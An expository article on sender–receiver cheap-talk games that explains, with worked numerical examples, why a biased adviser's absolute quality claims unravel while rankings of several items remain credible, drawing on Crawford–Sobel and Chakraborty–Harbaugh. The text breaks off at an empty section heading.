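# Rankings from a Biased Sender: When Comparative Reports Are Credible and Absolute Claims Are Not

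## The sender–receiver game and what absolute claims can convey

In game theory, a sender–receiver game is a model of advice. The sender has private information and reports on it, and the receiver hears the report and acts. The model gets interesting when they want somewhat different things. For example, a stock analyst earns more when clients buy, a professor wants her students to get jobs, and a lobbyist wants a bill to look better than it is. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) points to uses of the standard version in accounting, political science and zoology.

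A sender with a motive to exaggerate can make absolute claims or rank items against each other. An absolute claim describes the quality of a single item, such as "good" or a score of 8 out of 10. A ranking orders two or more items but gives no direct information about how good they are. Game theorists have found that rankings can remain credible after absolute claims have lost all credibility, and the explanation depends on why absolute claims fail. That part of the theory goes back to Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and it gives exact numbers in a simple case.

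### The adviser and the user

Suppose an adviser knows the quality of some software tools that a user might adopt. Each tool's quality is a number between 0 and 1. The user knows only that every value in that range is equally likely and that one tool's quality gives no information about another's. The adviser wants the user to overvalue the tools.

For now, take a single tool of quality $\theta$. The user hears the adviser's report and settles on an action $a$, which here is the value the user puts on the tool. (That value might decide how much the user pays for it, or how much work the user trusts it with.) The standard payoffs are quadratic:

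$$u_R = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad u_S = -(a-\theta-b)^2$$

The user, as receiver, does best when $a = \theta$. The adviser, as sender, does best when $a = \theta + b$. The bias $b$ is how far the sender's ideal action lies above the receiver's for the same true quality. A bias of 0.1 might describe an adviser who earns a commission but also has to face customers who feel badly misled. This adviser wants a tool of quality 0.5 to pass for a 0.6, but not for a 0.9.

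The derivation below relies on two consequences of squared losses. A user who knows only that the quality lies in an interval does best to choose the midpoint, and an adviser comparing two possible actions prefers the one closer to $\theta + b$.

The report itself is cheap talk. The user cannot verify it, and it commits nobody to anything. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the formal condition, which is that the message affects either player's payoff only through the action that follows. "This tool scores 0.8" therefore means whatever the user can infer from the adviser's choice to send it.

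The adviser's strategy assigns a message to every quality, and the user's strategy assigns an action to every message. The two strategies form an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing strategy alone and the user's inferences are consistent with the adviser's strategy.

There is always an equilibrium in which the adviser sends messages unrelated to the quality, and the user ignores them and picks 0.5 every time. Neither gains by changing, because the user would ignore informative messages and the adviser's messages contain no information to use. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Sobel points out that it exists even when the two players' interests coincide completely. The important question is whether the game has any other equilibrium. Chakraborty and Harbaugh call an equilibrium influential if at least two of the messages the sender uses lead the receiver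 to act differently.

### Why exact reports unravel

In the most hopeful case, the adviser reports the exact quality and the user believes the report. But with a bias of 0.1, an adviser whose tool has quality 0.5 can get the ideal action of 0.6 by reporting 0.6, and will do so. A user who expects this subtracts 0.1 from every report. The adviser then reports 0.7 to get 0.6, and the user has to subtract 0.2. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's slides for *Comparative Cheap Talk* describe how the exaggeration and the discount keep growing until the user ignores the reports and relies on the average quality.

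Exact reporting is unstable under any code, for every bias above zero. If the user could work out the exact quality from the message, the user would set $a = \theta$, and an adviser with a 0.5 tool could send whatever message goes with 0.6. The same reasoning rules out exact reporting over only part of the range, because an adviser inside that part could gain by passing the tool off as slightly better.

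The adviser loses from this too. If the adviser always reported exactly and the user always believed it, the adviser's expected loss would be $b^2$, or 0.01. When the user ignores every report, the adviser loses $b^2$ plus the variance of the quality, 1/12, for a total of about 0.093. The adviser would be much better off with a reputation for precision, but the user knows that the adviser gains by exaggerating the quality of any given tool.

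### Deriving the intervals

What can survive is vagueness. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender splits the range of possible qualities into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the quality lies in. (Their theorem covers a much wider class of payoffs and distributions than the uniform, quadratic case here. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

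The adviser's ideal action rises with the quality of the tool. So for any two actions, the adviser prefers the lower one when quality is below some cut-off and the higher one when quality is above it. The qualities that lead to any one action therefore form an interval. The intervals have boundaries $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$ and lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$. When the user learns which interval the quality is in, the user picks the midpoint of that interval.

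A boundary is stable only at a quality where the adviser is indifferent between the two neighbouring actions. If an adviser whose tool is exactly on the boundary strictly preferred the upper action, so would an adviser whose tool is slightly worse, since their ideals are nearly the same. That second adviser would report the upper interval, contrary to the supposed strategy. Likewise, if the adviser on the boundary strictly preferred the lower action, an adviser with a slightly better tool would report the lower interval.

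Indifference means equal distance from the adviser's ideal. The lower action lies $\ell_i/2$ below the boundary and the upper action lies $\ell_{i+1}/2$ above it. The ideal itself lies $b$ above the boundary. This gives

$$\frac{\ell_i}{2} + b = \frac{\ell_{i+1}}{2} - b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell_{i+1} = \ell_i + 4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. The bias adds $b$ to one distance and subtracts $b$ from the other, so the half-lengths must differ by $2b$ and the full lengths by $4b$.

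*Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) shows that, with quadratic payoffs and actions that rise from one interval to the next, indifference between neighbouring intervals at each boundary is enough to keep every sender from misreporting. This holds whether the sender would claim the next interval or skip several to claim something much better.

The lengths have to add up to 1, which fixes the first of them:

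$$N\ell_1 + 4b\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (N-1)) = N\ell_1 + 2bN(N-1) = 1, \qquad \ell_1 = \frac{1}{N} - 2b(N-1).$$

An equilibrium with $N$ intervals exists exactly when $\ell_1$ is positive, that is, when $b < 1/(2N(N-1))$. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the resulting thresholds: two intervals need a bias below 1/4, three need a bias below 1/12, and four need a bias below 1/24. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, a paper that turns the game into a test for language models, solve the condition for the largest possible number of intervals:

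$$N(b) = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \frac{2}{b}}\, \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, with values that are already whole left unchanged. This is the most the adviser can convey in equilibrium, though real senders, both human and AI, often reveal more.

### A bias of 0.1

With $b = 0.1$ the expression inside the brackets is 1.79, so the adviser can use at most two intervals. Three would need a first interval of length 1/3 − 0.4, which is negative. With two, the lower interval has length 1/2 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the upper has length 0.7. The adviser in effect reports either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the user responds with the midpoint of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65.

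An adviser with a tool of quality 0.3 would like the user to value it at 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so the adviser is indifferent between them. For a tool of quality 0.2, the adviser's ideal is 0.3. That is 0.15 from the low action and 0.35 from the high one, so the adviser admits that the tool is poor. The admission is credible because the high action would overshoot even the adviser's inflated ideal by more than the low action would fall short of it.

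An even split would be more useful to the user, but it isn't stable. If the boundary were at 0.5, the user would respond with 0.25 or 0.75. Every adviser with a tool between 0.4 and 0.5 has an ideal action above 0.5, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, and so would claim to be in the upper half. Lowering the boundary widens the upper category and puts the user's response to it further above the tool at the boundary. The boundary has to fall until an adviser with a tool just below it no longer wants to claim the upper category.

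Within an interval of length $\ell$, the user's expected squared error is $\ell^2/12$. The quality falls in that interval with probability $\ell$, so the total expected error is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12. Here that is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, with no information. Two crude categories therefore remove a bit more than 60% of the user's error, which seems a lot for an adviser whom the user has good reason to distrust.

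However, the remaining error is only 0.0075 after a bad report, compared with about 0.041 after a good one. The intervals lengthen towards the top for any positive bias that permits communication, so a biased adviser's criticism is more precise than their praise.

The table shows the most informative equilibrium at several levels of bias. The rows for 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 come from Hasani Balyani and colleagues; the other two follow from the same formulas.

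| Bias $b$ | Most intervals | Boundaries between them | User's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.0308 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

The number of intervals can be a misleading measure of how much information the adviser conveys. At a bias of $b = 0.08$, the adviser has three messages, but the lowest covers only qualities below 0.013, or about one tool in 75. Using two intervals instead would raise the user's error only from 0.0263 to 0.0272. With $N$ intervals, the error is $\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$. The first term is the error that equal intervals would leave, and the second is the error added because the intervals have to be uneven. At $b = 0.1$ with two intervals,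 the terms are about 0.021 and 0.010.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, and in general the game has one equilibrium for each number of intervals from 1 up to the maximum. Researchers usually focus on the most informative one. Crawford and Sobel justified this by showing that, under some further assumptions, which the uniform-quadratic case satisfies, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they compare equilibria before the sender learns the quality. At $b = 0.1$, moving from babbling to two intervals cuts the user's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the adviser's from 0.093 to 0.041.

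The proviso matters because an adviser who already knows that the tool has quality 0.35 would prefer babbling to the informative equilibrium. This adviser wants an action of 0.45, and babbling leads to 0.5, whereas the informative equilibrium leads to 0.65.

Sobel describes a second argument, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, that does not have this weakness. It rules out any equilibrium in which the sender with the lowest possible quality would rather have the receiver know the truth. With a worthless tool and a bias of 0.1, the adviser's ideal action is 0.1. Babbling gives 0.5, which is 0.4 too high, while the truth would give 0, which is only 0.1 too low. Babbling therefore fails the test, because this adviser would rather reveal the truth. In the two-interval equilibrium the same adviser gets 0.15 and gains nothing by revealing it, so that equilibrium passes. Neither argument proves that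 people will coordinate on the informative equilibrium, but both make it the natural benchmark. Using it is also the choice more generous to absolute claims.

### Where absolute claims stop working

With two intervals, the boundary is at $1/2 - 2b$. It falls as the bias $b$ grows and reaches 0 at $b = 1/4$, where the lower interval disappears and only the babbling equilibrium remains.

To see why the cutoff is 1/4, suppose that only an adviser with a worthless tool sends the bad report, so the user responds to it with 0 and to the good report with about 0.5. If the bias is 1/4, this adviser's ideal action is 0.25, exactly halfway between the two responses. With any larger bias, the adviser would rather send the good report and have the tool pass for an average one. Nobody is then left to send the bad report, so the user learns nothing from the good one.

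With a quadratic payoff, the adviser still cares slightly about overshooting, but many real senders do not. An adviser on a straight commission, for example, wants the user to value the tool as highly as possible, whatever its quality. Sobel gives a short argument that cheap talk about a single item then fails completely. Suppose two messages led to different actions. Every adviser, with a good tool or a bad one, would send the message that led to the higher action, and the other message would go unused. So in equilibrium the user takes only one action. Sobel's example is a job applicant who can describe their ability for free. All applicants make whatever claim brings the highest wage, so they all end up with the same wage.

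Both failures occur because an influential equilibrium requires senders with different information to want different actions from the receiver. When the bias is small, an adviser with a poor tool still wants a lower action than an adviser with a good one, and the available actions are far enough apart that the two prefer different ones. A large bias outweighs this difference, and if every adviser wants the highest action, there is no difference.

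Adding more tools does not make the adviser's report more informative if he makes a separate absolute claim about each. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's slides, the professor announces that all of her students will win Nobel prizes, which is no more useful to an employer than the same claim about one student. Their remedy is to have the sender compare the items with each other, since ranking one above another praises the first and criticizes the second.

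These negative results also depend on reports being free, unverifiable and non-binding. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where a sender may withhold information but cannot lie. Under disclosure, the adviser with the best tool proves its quality, which lowers the user's opinion of everyone who stays silent. The adviser with the next-best tool then has reason to offer proof too, and so on down to the bottom. Sobel states this result for senders who all want a higher action, so an adviser whose cheap talk conveys nothing would disclose everything. Costly reports can also separate good tools from bad if they cost less to make for a better tool, as a warranty does, but in the standard model every sender except the one with the lowest quality then wastes money on the signal. If the adviser could commit to a reporting rule before learning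 the quality, it would do best to report exactly, and its expected loss would be 0.01 instead of 0.041 at a bias of 0.1. If instead the user could commit to accepting whatever valuation the adviser picks, the user's error would be at most $b^2 = 0.01$, a third of what it is under cheap talk. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that decision makers in the one-dimensional model often do prefer to delegate like this. Delegating to an adviser on a straight commission would be much worse, because that adviser would set every valuation to 1 and leave the user with an expected squared error of 1/3, four times the error from ignoring the adviser.

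## Why a ranking can be believed when an absolute claim cannot

Suppose the adviser says only that tool A is better than tool B. The adviser would like to raise the user's opinion of both tools, but a ranking can't do that, so the only possible lie is to reverse the order. In *Comparative cheap talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh worked out when an adviser has no reason to tell that lie.

### Two tools

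As before, the tools' qualities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Two points drawn this way divide the interval into three gaps, which by symmetry have the same average length, 1/3. The worse tool therefore has an expected quality of 1/3 and the better one 2/3. If a user believes the ranking, they value the tools at those numbers.

Suppose A has quality 0.9, B has quality 0.5 and the bias is 0.1. The adviser would like valuations of 1.0 and 0.6. An honest ranking puts A at 2/3 and B at 1/3, and the adviser's squared losses total 0.182. Reversing the order brings B close to the adviser's ideal but leaves A far too low, and the losses total 0.449.

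If the bias rises to 1, the adviser would like valuations of 1.9 and 1.5, which are higher than any quality a tool could have, and an absolute claim from this adviser conveys nothing. The adviser's loss is now 2.882 from the honest ranking and 3.149 from the reversed one. Both losses are much larger than before, but the honest ranking is still better by 0.267, the same margin as at a bias of 0.1.

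The algebra explains why. Let the user give valuation $h$ to the tool ranked first and a lower valuation $l$ to the other, and let the true qualities be $\theta > \theta'$. The adviser's gain from ranking honestly instead of in reverse is

$$\big[(h-\theta'-b)^2 + (l-\theta-b)^2\big] - \big[(h-\theta-b)^2 + (l-\theta'-b)^2\big] = 2(h-l)(\theta-\theta').$$

The adviser and the user disagree only about the total valuation. The adviser wants a higher total, but the total is $h + l$ whichever order the adviser reports, so this disagreement doesn't affect the choice of order. The adviser's ideal valuations are $\theta + b$ and $\theta' + b$, so the bias cancels in the difference between them, $\theta - \theta'$, which is also the difference the user wants.

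The ranking is credible, but the user learns nothing from it about the tools' total quality. If the tools have qualities of 0.10 and 0.05, the user still values them at 2/3 and 1/3. If they have qualities of 0.95 and 0.90, the user undervalues both, and a strongly biased adviser cannot correct the mistake by adding that both tools are excellent, since the adviser would add that however good the tools were.

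### Theorem 1

Chakraborty and Harbaugh's first theorem extends the argument to any number of items and to many payoffs other than the quadratic. It requires the items to be alike in advance, meaning that swapping the labels on any two would leave the joint distribution of qualities unchanged. The items may be correlated, but only symmetrically. Each player's total payoff must be a sum over the items, with the same payoff function for every item, and both players' payoff functions must be supermodular.

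A payoff is supermodular if raising the action is worth more when the true quality is higher. More exactly, for any two actions $a > a'$, the difference $u(\theta, a) - u(\theta, a')$ never falls as $\theta$ rises. The quadratic payoffs are supermodular for both players because this difference depends on $\theta$ only through the term $2(a-a')\theta$.

Under these conditions, a complete ranking of the items is an equilibrium. So is every partial ranking, in which the sender sorts the items into ordered groups.

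The proof has to show that the receiver responds to a higher rank with a higher action, and that the sender then has no reason to misreport. For any quality threshold, an item ranked higher in an honest ranking is at least as likely to exceed it as an item ranked lower. A receiver with a supermodular payoff therefore takes at least as high an action for the higher-ranked item.

For the sender, take any false ranking. Somewhere in it, a better item of quality $\theta$ gets a low action $l$ while a worse item of quality $\theta'$ gets a high action $h$. Swapping the two cannot hurt the sender, because supermodularity gives

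$$u_S(\theta,h) - u_S(\theta,l) \;\ge\; u_S(\theta',h) - u_S(\theta',l).$$

The left side is the sender's gain from moving the better item up, and the right side is the loss from moving the worse item down. Starting from any false ranking, the sender can swap the worst item into last place, then the second-worst into the place above it, and so on until the ranking is true. Each swap leaves the sender at least as well off, so no false ranking gives the sender a better outcome than the true one.

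With three tools, for example, the user values the tool ranked last at 1/4, the second at 1/2 and the first at 3/4. Suppose the tools' qualities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the adviser ranks the 0.5 tool first, the 0.2 tool second and the 0.9 tool last. Swapping the 0.2 and 0.9 tools raises the adviser's payoff by 0.35, and then swapping the 0.9 and 0.5 tools raises it by another 0.20. The lie therefore lowered the adviser's payoff by 0.55, whatever the bias.

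The proof relies on the bias being the same for every item, but the bias can be any size. In the quadratic case, every complete ranking produces the same set of valuations, so the order affects the adviser's payoff only through $2\sum_k a_k\theta_k$, which the true ranking maximizes. The bias enters as $2b\sum_k a_k$, which is the same for every order. If the biases differed between items, that term would become $2\sum_k b_k a_k$, and the adviser might gain by ranking a favoured item above its true position.

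The user also doesn't need to know the adviser's bias, $b$, to interpret a ranking, because "A is better than B" means the same thing at every bias. With separate absolute claims, the boundary between "bad" and "good" depends on $b$, so a user who misjudges the adviser's motives also misreads the report.

Theorem 1 also covers senders who cannot make credible claims in the single-item theory. Crawford and Sobel's model also assumes supermodular payoffs, but it requires the sender's payoff to peak at an intermediate action, and Theorem 1 does not. For example, an adviser whose success fee equals a tool's quality times the user's valuation of it always wants the highest valuation for every tool, so the adviser's absolute claims are not credible. But a high valuation earns the adviser a larger fee on a better tool, which favors an honest ranking. With qualities of 0.9 and 0.5, an honest ranking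 earns the adviser 0.767 and a reversed one 0.633.

The theorem shows only that the user can believe a ranking in equilibrium. Babbling is also an equilibrium here, so the user may ignore the ranking instead. Even a ranking that the user believes has no influence if the user would take the same action whatever the ranking.

### When the two sides disagree about which item should get more

Some senders gain most when the receiver overvalues the worst item. A shop may want to clear stock it cannot otherwise sell, or a manager may recommend colleagues for transfer to get rid of the weak ones. These senders' payoffs are submodular, meaning that a higher action is worth less to them when the true quality is higher. Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that comparative cheap talk is not credible when the sender's payoff is strictly submodular and the receiver's is strictly supermodular.

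For example, let the adviser's payoff from a tool be $(1-\theta)$ times the valuation. With the 0.9 and 0.5 tools, the adviser now gets 0.233 from an honest ranking and 0.367 from a reversed one. The swap inequality is now reversed, so every swap towards the truth lowers the adviser's payoff.

Reading the ranking backwards doesn't help the user. If the user took "A is better" to mean that B is better, the adviser would say whatever gave the worse tool the higher valuation. The user would then know that this tool was worse and would no longer want to value it more highly.

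In this case, unlike the earlier ones, the user and the adviser share a motive, which can be to give more to the stronger tool or to the weaker one. If the user is allocating hours of testing, for example, both may prefer to spend the extra hours on the weaker tool. Both payoffs are then submodular, but a ranking is still credible, because relabelling the action as "hours not spent on testing" makes both payoffs supermodular.

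In bargaining, the rules decide whether a party has a motive to lie about its ranking. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2003), in *Cheap talk comparisons in multi-issue bargaining*, study a party that can say which of two issues matters more to it before the other side makes an offer. If the offer bundles both issues, the statement is credible even though the two sides' interests are directly opposed on each issue. The other side can concede more on the issue that matters more, which makes agreement more likely. According to another version of the paper, *Credible Comparisons in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, if the sides settle the issues separately, the party lies about which one matters more.

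### How much a ranking conveys

Because a ranking does not reveal the total, it can seem like a poor substitute for absolute information. In the uniform case, the user's error has a simple formula.

Suppose the adviser ranks $N$ independent tools. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into $N+1$ gaps of equal average length, so the user values the $j$-th worst tool at $j/(N+1)$. Before hearing the ranking, the user faces a variance of 1/12 for each tool. The ranking removes the part of that variance that lies between the ranks, which is the variance of the numbers $1/(N+1), \dots, N/(N+1)$. Since the whole numbers from 1 to $N$ have variance $(N^2-1)/12$, the expected squared error per tool that remains is

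$$\frac{1}{12} - \frac{N^2-1}{12(N+1)^2} = \frac{1}{12} - \frac{N-1}{12(N+1)} = \frac{1}{6(N+1)}.$$

With one tool this is 1/12, the same error as with no information. With two tools it is 1/18, so a single comparison reduces the user's error on each tool by a third, even when the adviser's bias is very large.

A ranking can be compared with separate absolute claims about each tool, in the most informative equilibrium that the bias allows. At $b = 0.1$, an absolute claim can only place a tool in one of two intervals, which leaves an error of 0.0308. Ranking four tools leaves a slightly larger error, 0.0333, but ranking five leaves a smaller one, 0.0278. At a bias of 1/4 or more, absolute claims convey nothing, so ranking even two tools is more informative.

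| Bias $b$ | User's error per tool with separate absolute claims | Fewest tools for which a full ranking does better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 50 |
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 12 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 4 |
| 0.25 or more | 0.0833 | 2 |

So an adviser with little bias and few tools does better with absolute claims. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that for any given number of items, interval reports do better if the bias is small enough, and that for any given bias above zero, the ranking does better if there are enough items. The adviser and the user agree on which kind of report is better, because in both equilibria the user's valuation equals the expected quality given the report, which makes the adviser's expected loss per tool the user's error plus $b^2$.

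The table compares only two of the possible equilibria, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh do not try to characterize them all. When the bias is small, some mixture of ranking and absolute claims might be better than either alone.

Interval reports and rankings also differ in where they are least precise. Interval reports are more precise about bad tools than good ones. A full ranking of tools with uniformly distributed quality is equally precise about the best and the worst, and least precise about the middle, because the variance of the $j$-th worst of $N$ tools is $j(N+1-j)/((N+1)^2(N+2))$. With five tools, the user's expected squared error is about 0.020 for the best and the worst, and about 0.036 for the third. A ranking therefore suits a user who only wants to know which tool to pick, since interval reports are least precise about the best tools.

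### Long rankings and the shared level

The formula $1/(6(N+1))$ goes to zero as the list gets longer. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's second theorem extends this result beyond the uniform distribution. If the items are independent draws from the same distribution, both players' payoffs per item under a complete ranking approach what they would be if the receiver knew every quality exactly.

The proof relies on the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, a law of large numbers for whole distributions. In a long list, the tool four-fifths of the way up almost certainly has a quality close to the 80th percentile of the distribution. A user who knows the distribution can therefore estimate a tool's quality from its rank. With 100 tools whose qualities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the 80th from the bottom has an expected quality of 0.79, and the user's typical error is about 0.04.

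If an adviser with a bias of 0.1 sets every valuation, the user's squared error is 0.01 per tool, however many tools there are. A ranking gives a smaller error when there are at least 16 tools. As the number of tools grows, the user's payoff approaches the full-information payoff, which no mechanism could improve on. The adviser's expected loss falls towards $b^2$, the same loss as if the user could rely on exact reports.

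A long ranking can be credible even though exact reports unravel, as shown earlier, because the adviser cannot make a mediocre tool look slightly better without making others look worse. If 100 tools are ranked from worst to best, the adviser can move the 50th up to 60th place only by pushing ten others down one place each. The user's valuation of the promoted tool then rises by 10/101, and the valuations of the other ten fall by 1/101 each.

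The adviser reveals only the order, and the user infers the levels from what they already knew about the distribution. The average quality of 100 independent tools is almost certain to be close to 0.5, so the user doesn't need the adviser to report it. This argument fails if the average is uncertain.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of an analyst ranking stocks. The value of stock $k$ is $\theta_k = \phi + \varepsilon_k$, where $\phi$ is the overall direction of the market, common to all stocks, and $\varepsilon_k$ is specific to the stock. A long ranking reveals every $\varepsilon_k$ but nothing about $\phi$, because adding the same amount to every stock leaves the order unchanged. An analyst can therefore credibly identify the best stock in a market that is about to crash, but investors will not learn about the crash from the ranking.

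The same thing would happen with tools that all depended on one untested method. Suppose the shared part and the specific part of a tool's quality are each uniform between 0 and 1/2. With no information, the user's expected squared error is 1/24, or 0.042. After a ranking of $N$ tools it is

$$\frac{1}{48} + \frac{1}{24(N+1)}.$$

As the list grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving the first, which is the variance of the shared part. With 100 tools the error is 0.0212, about half the error with no information and 13 times the error for 100 independent tools. These errors also don't average out, because if the shared method is worse than expected, the user overvalues every tool on the list.

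Theorem 1 still holds here because the tools are alike in advance, so the user can believe the ranking, though it doesn't show how good the tools are as a group. The adviser could make an absolute claim about the shared level, but with a long list that is in effect the single-item game. Because the shared part covers only half the range in this example, the bias at which such claims stop working is also halved, to 1/8.

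### Quotas and linked decisions

A ranking restricts the adviser the way a grading curve restricts a teacher. Under a curve, a lenient teacher can't give one student an A without choosing another who won't get one. Economists have mostly studied such quotas as rules the receiver commits to beforehand, and the results are stronger in that case.

In *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011), a principal delegates several decisions, such as students' grades, to an agent with an unknown bias. The agent might prefer high grades, low grades, or too many at both extremes. The principal knows only that they both want better students to have higher grades (the supermodularity condition). The principal fixes a list of grades, the agent ranks the students to determine who gets which, and every such agent ranks honestly. Frankel proves that if the principal can't rule out any agent of this kind, no other mechanism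 gives the principal a better payoff against the worst possible agent. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), the receiver likewise commits to a fixed overall distribution of actions, and such quota rules are optimal even when the receiver is unsure of the sender's preferences and what information the sender can supply.

If the principal knows more about the bias, a looser rule can be better. Frankel shows that when the payoffs are quadratic and the bias is a constant of unknown size, the best rule fixes only the total. For example, the teacher may give any grades as long as the class average is 3.0. For the two tools, the valuations must add up to 1, and the adviser then makes the gap between them equal to the true gap. The adviser reports tools worth 0.9 and 0.5 as 0.7 and 0.3. The user's expected error per tool is 1/24, or about 0.042, compared with 0.056 under a ranking.

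In this example the user doesn't even have to commit to the total. By symmetry, the user still expects an average of 0.5 after learning the exact gap between the tools. So "A is better than B by 0.4" can be credible cheap talk, and the user can sometimes believe more than a plain ranking.

The credibility of a claim about the size of the gap depends on the details of the payoff. The adviser on a success fee would always score the better tool 1 and the other 0. The user's expected error would then be 1/6, twice the error from ignoring the adviser. The same adviser ranks the tools honestly. A ranking omits the size of the gap, but it is credible for every supermodular payoff.

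Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, find a similar division between totals and differences in a different setting, where a manager knows the ideal budgets for two products and an owner can take in only one number. The manager doesn't want to inflate the budgets, but she cares more about getting the total right than the difference, while the owner cares mostly about the first product. She can credibly report the ideal total or the ideal difference, but not the first product's budget on its own, because she would shade it to make up for the second product's needs. An adviser with a common bias can credibly report only the difference, because the bias distorts the total as well.

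*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives the most general result on linking, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh note its similarity to their own. In one of its examples, two people vote on a proposal that each may favor or oppose, mildly or strongly. When the votes tie, the person with stronger feelings should ideally win, but asking how strongly they feel is useless because both would claim to feel strongly. With two proposals, each voter can name the one they care about more. A voter with strong feelings about only one proposal has no reason to name the other, since that would mean winning ties on the proposal they care less about.

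Jackson and Sonnenschein's general mechanism links many independent copies of a decision and gives each participant a budget of reports. If a person would be "strongly against" in a quarter of cases on average, they must report "strongly against" in a quarter of the cases. The mechanism then treats the reports as true. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, for any efficient rule, there are equilibria in which people lie only as much as the budget forces them to, and that the fraction of lies goes to zero as the number of decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that one bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness was too tight. The theorem holds with a looser bound, and the fraction of lies still goes to zero.

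Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism closely resembles comparative cheap talk but differs in two ways. The mechanism commits to its rule in advance, while Chakraborty and Harbaugh's receiver chooses the best action after hearing the ranking. The valuations of 1/3 and 2/3 need no enforcement, because the receiver already wants to set them. A fixed budget of reports can also force an honest person to lie, as when a class has more excellent students than the curve has As. A full ranking never does this, since any set of items can be ordered, but the receiver's valuations will be too low when the set is unusually good.

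Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, bound the error that results when a quota doesn't fit the actual cases. The agent may then respond with a "cascade of lies". In grading, for example, a few students who deserved an A get a B, which pushes some B students down to a C, and so on. If a quota governs how often a doctor prescribes each of three medications and the doctor has 200 patients, the expected share who get the wrong one is at most 10%. More patients reduce this error, because the mix of cases becomes more predictable.

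If the regulator sets the quota wrongly, adding more patients does not correct it. Ball and Kattwinkel find that a small mistake does little damage. If the quota understates the need for one of the three medications by one percentage point, fewer than 2% of patients get the wrong medication, even when the doctor sees a great many. But a larger mistake in the quota means more patients get the wrong medication, and a regulator who has misjudged the whole population has the same problem as the investor who has a ranking of stocks but no information about the market.

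## Senders who care only about what the receiver does

An adviser paid a straight commission has state-independent preferences, meaning that the adviser's payoff depends only on what the receiver does. A politician has them too, because the politician gains a vote whether or not the voter is right to cast it.

The adviser in Theorem 1 ranked honestly because a high valuation was worth at least as much to the adviser on a better tool as on a worse one. For a seller who doesn't care about quality, a high valuation is worth the same on either tool, so the seller is indifferent between ranking them honestly and lying.

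Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, model an adviser who cares only about what the user does. The user knows the adviser's payoff function and values each tool at its expected quality given the adviser's message. They prove that an adviser who knows the quality of at least two tools can always make some comparative statement that the user can believe. This holds for any continuous payoff function and any distribution of qualities that gives every part of the range positive probability.

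### How indifference makes a statement credible

Suppose the adviser's payoff from the same two uniform tools is the sum of the user's valuations. If the user believes the ranking, they value the first tool at 2/3 and the second at 1/3, so the adviser gets 1 whichever tool comes first. The adviser gains nothing by reversing the order, so the user can believe the ranking in equilibrium.

The two orders give the adviser the same payoff here only because the adviser weights the two tools equally. If the adviser's payoff were twice the valuation of A plus the valuation of B, putting A first would give 5/3 and putting B first only 4/3. The adviser would always put A first, so the user would ignore the ranking. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's proof shows that a different comparison would still be credible.

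The two qualities can be plotted as a point in a square, with a straight line drawn through any fixed spot inside it. The adviser says which side of the line the point is on, and the user responds with the average of each quality on that side. For most lines, one message gives the adviser a higher payoff than the other. Rotating the line half a turn about the fixed spot returns it to its original position with the two sides swapped, so the message that gave the higher payoff now gives the lower one. The averages and the adviser's payoff from each message change continuously as the line rotates, so the two payoffs must be equal at some angle.

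At that angle the adviser has no reason to misreport the side. The user's two responses still differ, since each average lies inside its own region, and so the equilibrium is influential. (With more than two tools the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Chakraborty and Harbaugh then rely on the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which guarantees a zero for continuous functions that change sign between opposite points of a sphere.)

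An adviser who counts A twice can credibly report whether B's quality exceeds half of A's by more than 1/2. If the adviser reports that it does, the user values A at 1/3 and B at 5/6. Otherwise, the user values them at 5/9 and 7/18. The adviser's payoff is 3/2 in both cases. The user discounts praise for A, the tool the adviser would rather promote. Favourable news about A raises its valuation only from 0.50 to 0.56, while favourable news about B raises B's from 0.50 to 0.83.

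Credible advice can use more than two messages. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that if the adviser's payoff is a weighted sum of the valuations, an adviser with $N$ items can reveal almost everything except the weighted total, which leaves $N-1$ dimensions of honest advice. With equal weights and two tools whose values are uniformly distributed, the one remaining dimension is the exact difference between their values. An adviser with quadratic payoffs can also report this difference.

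### When the sender gains

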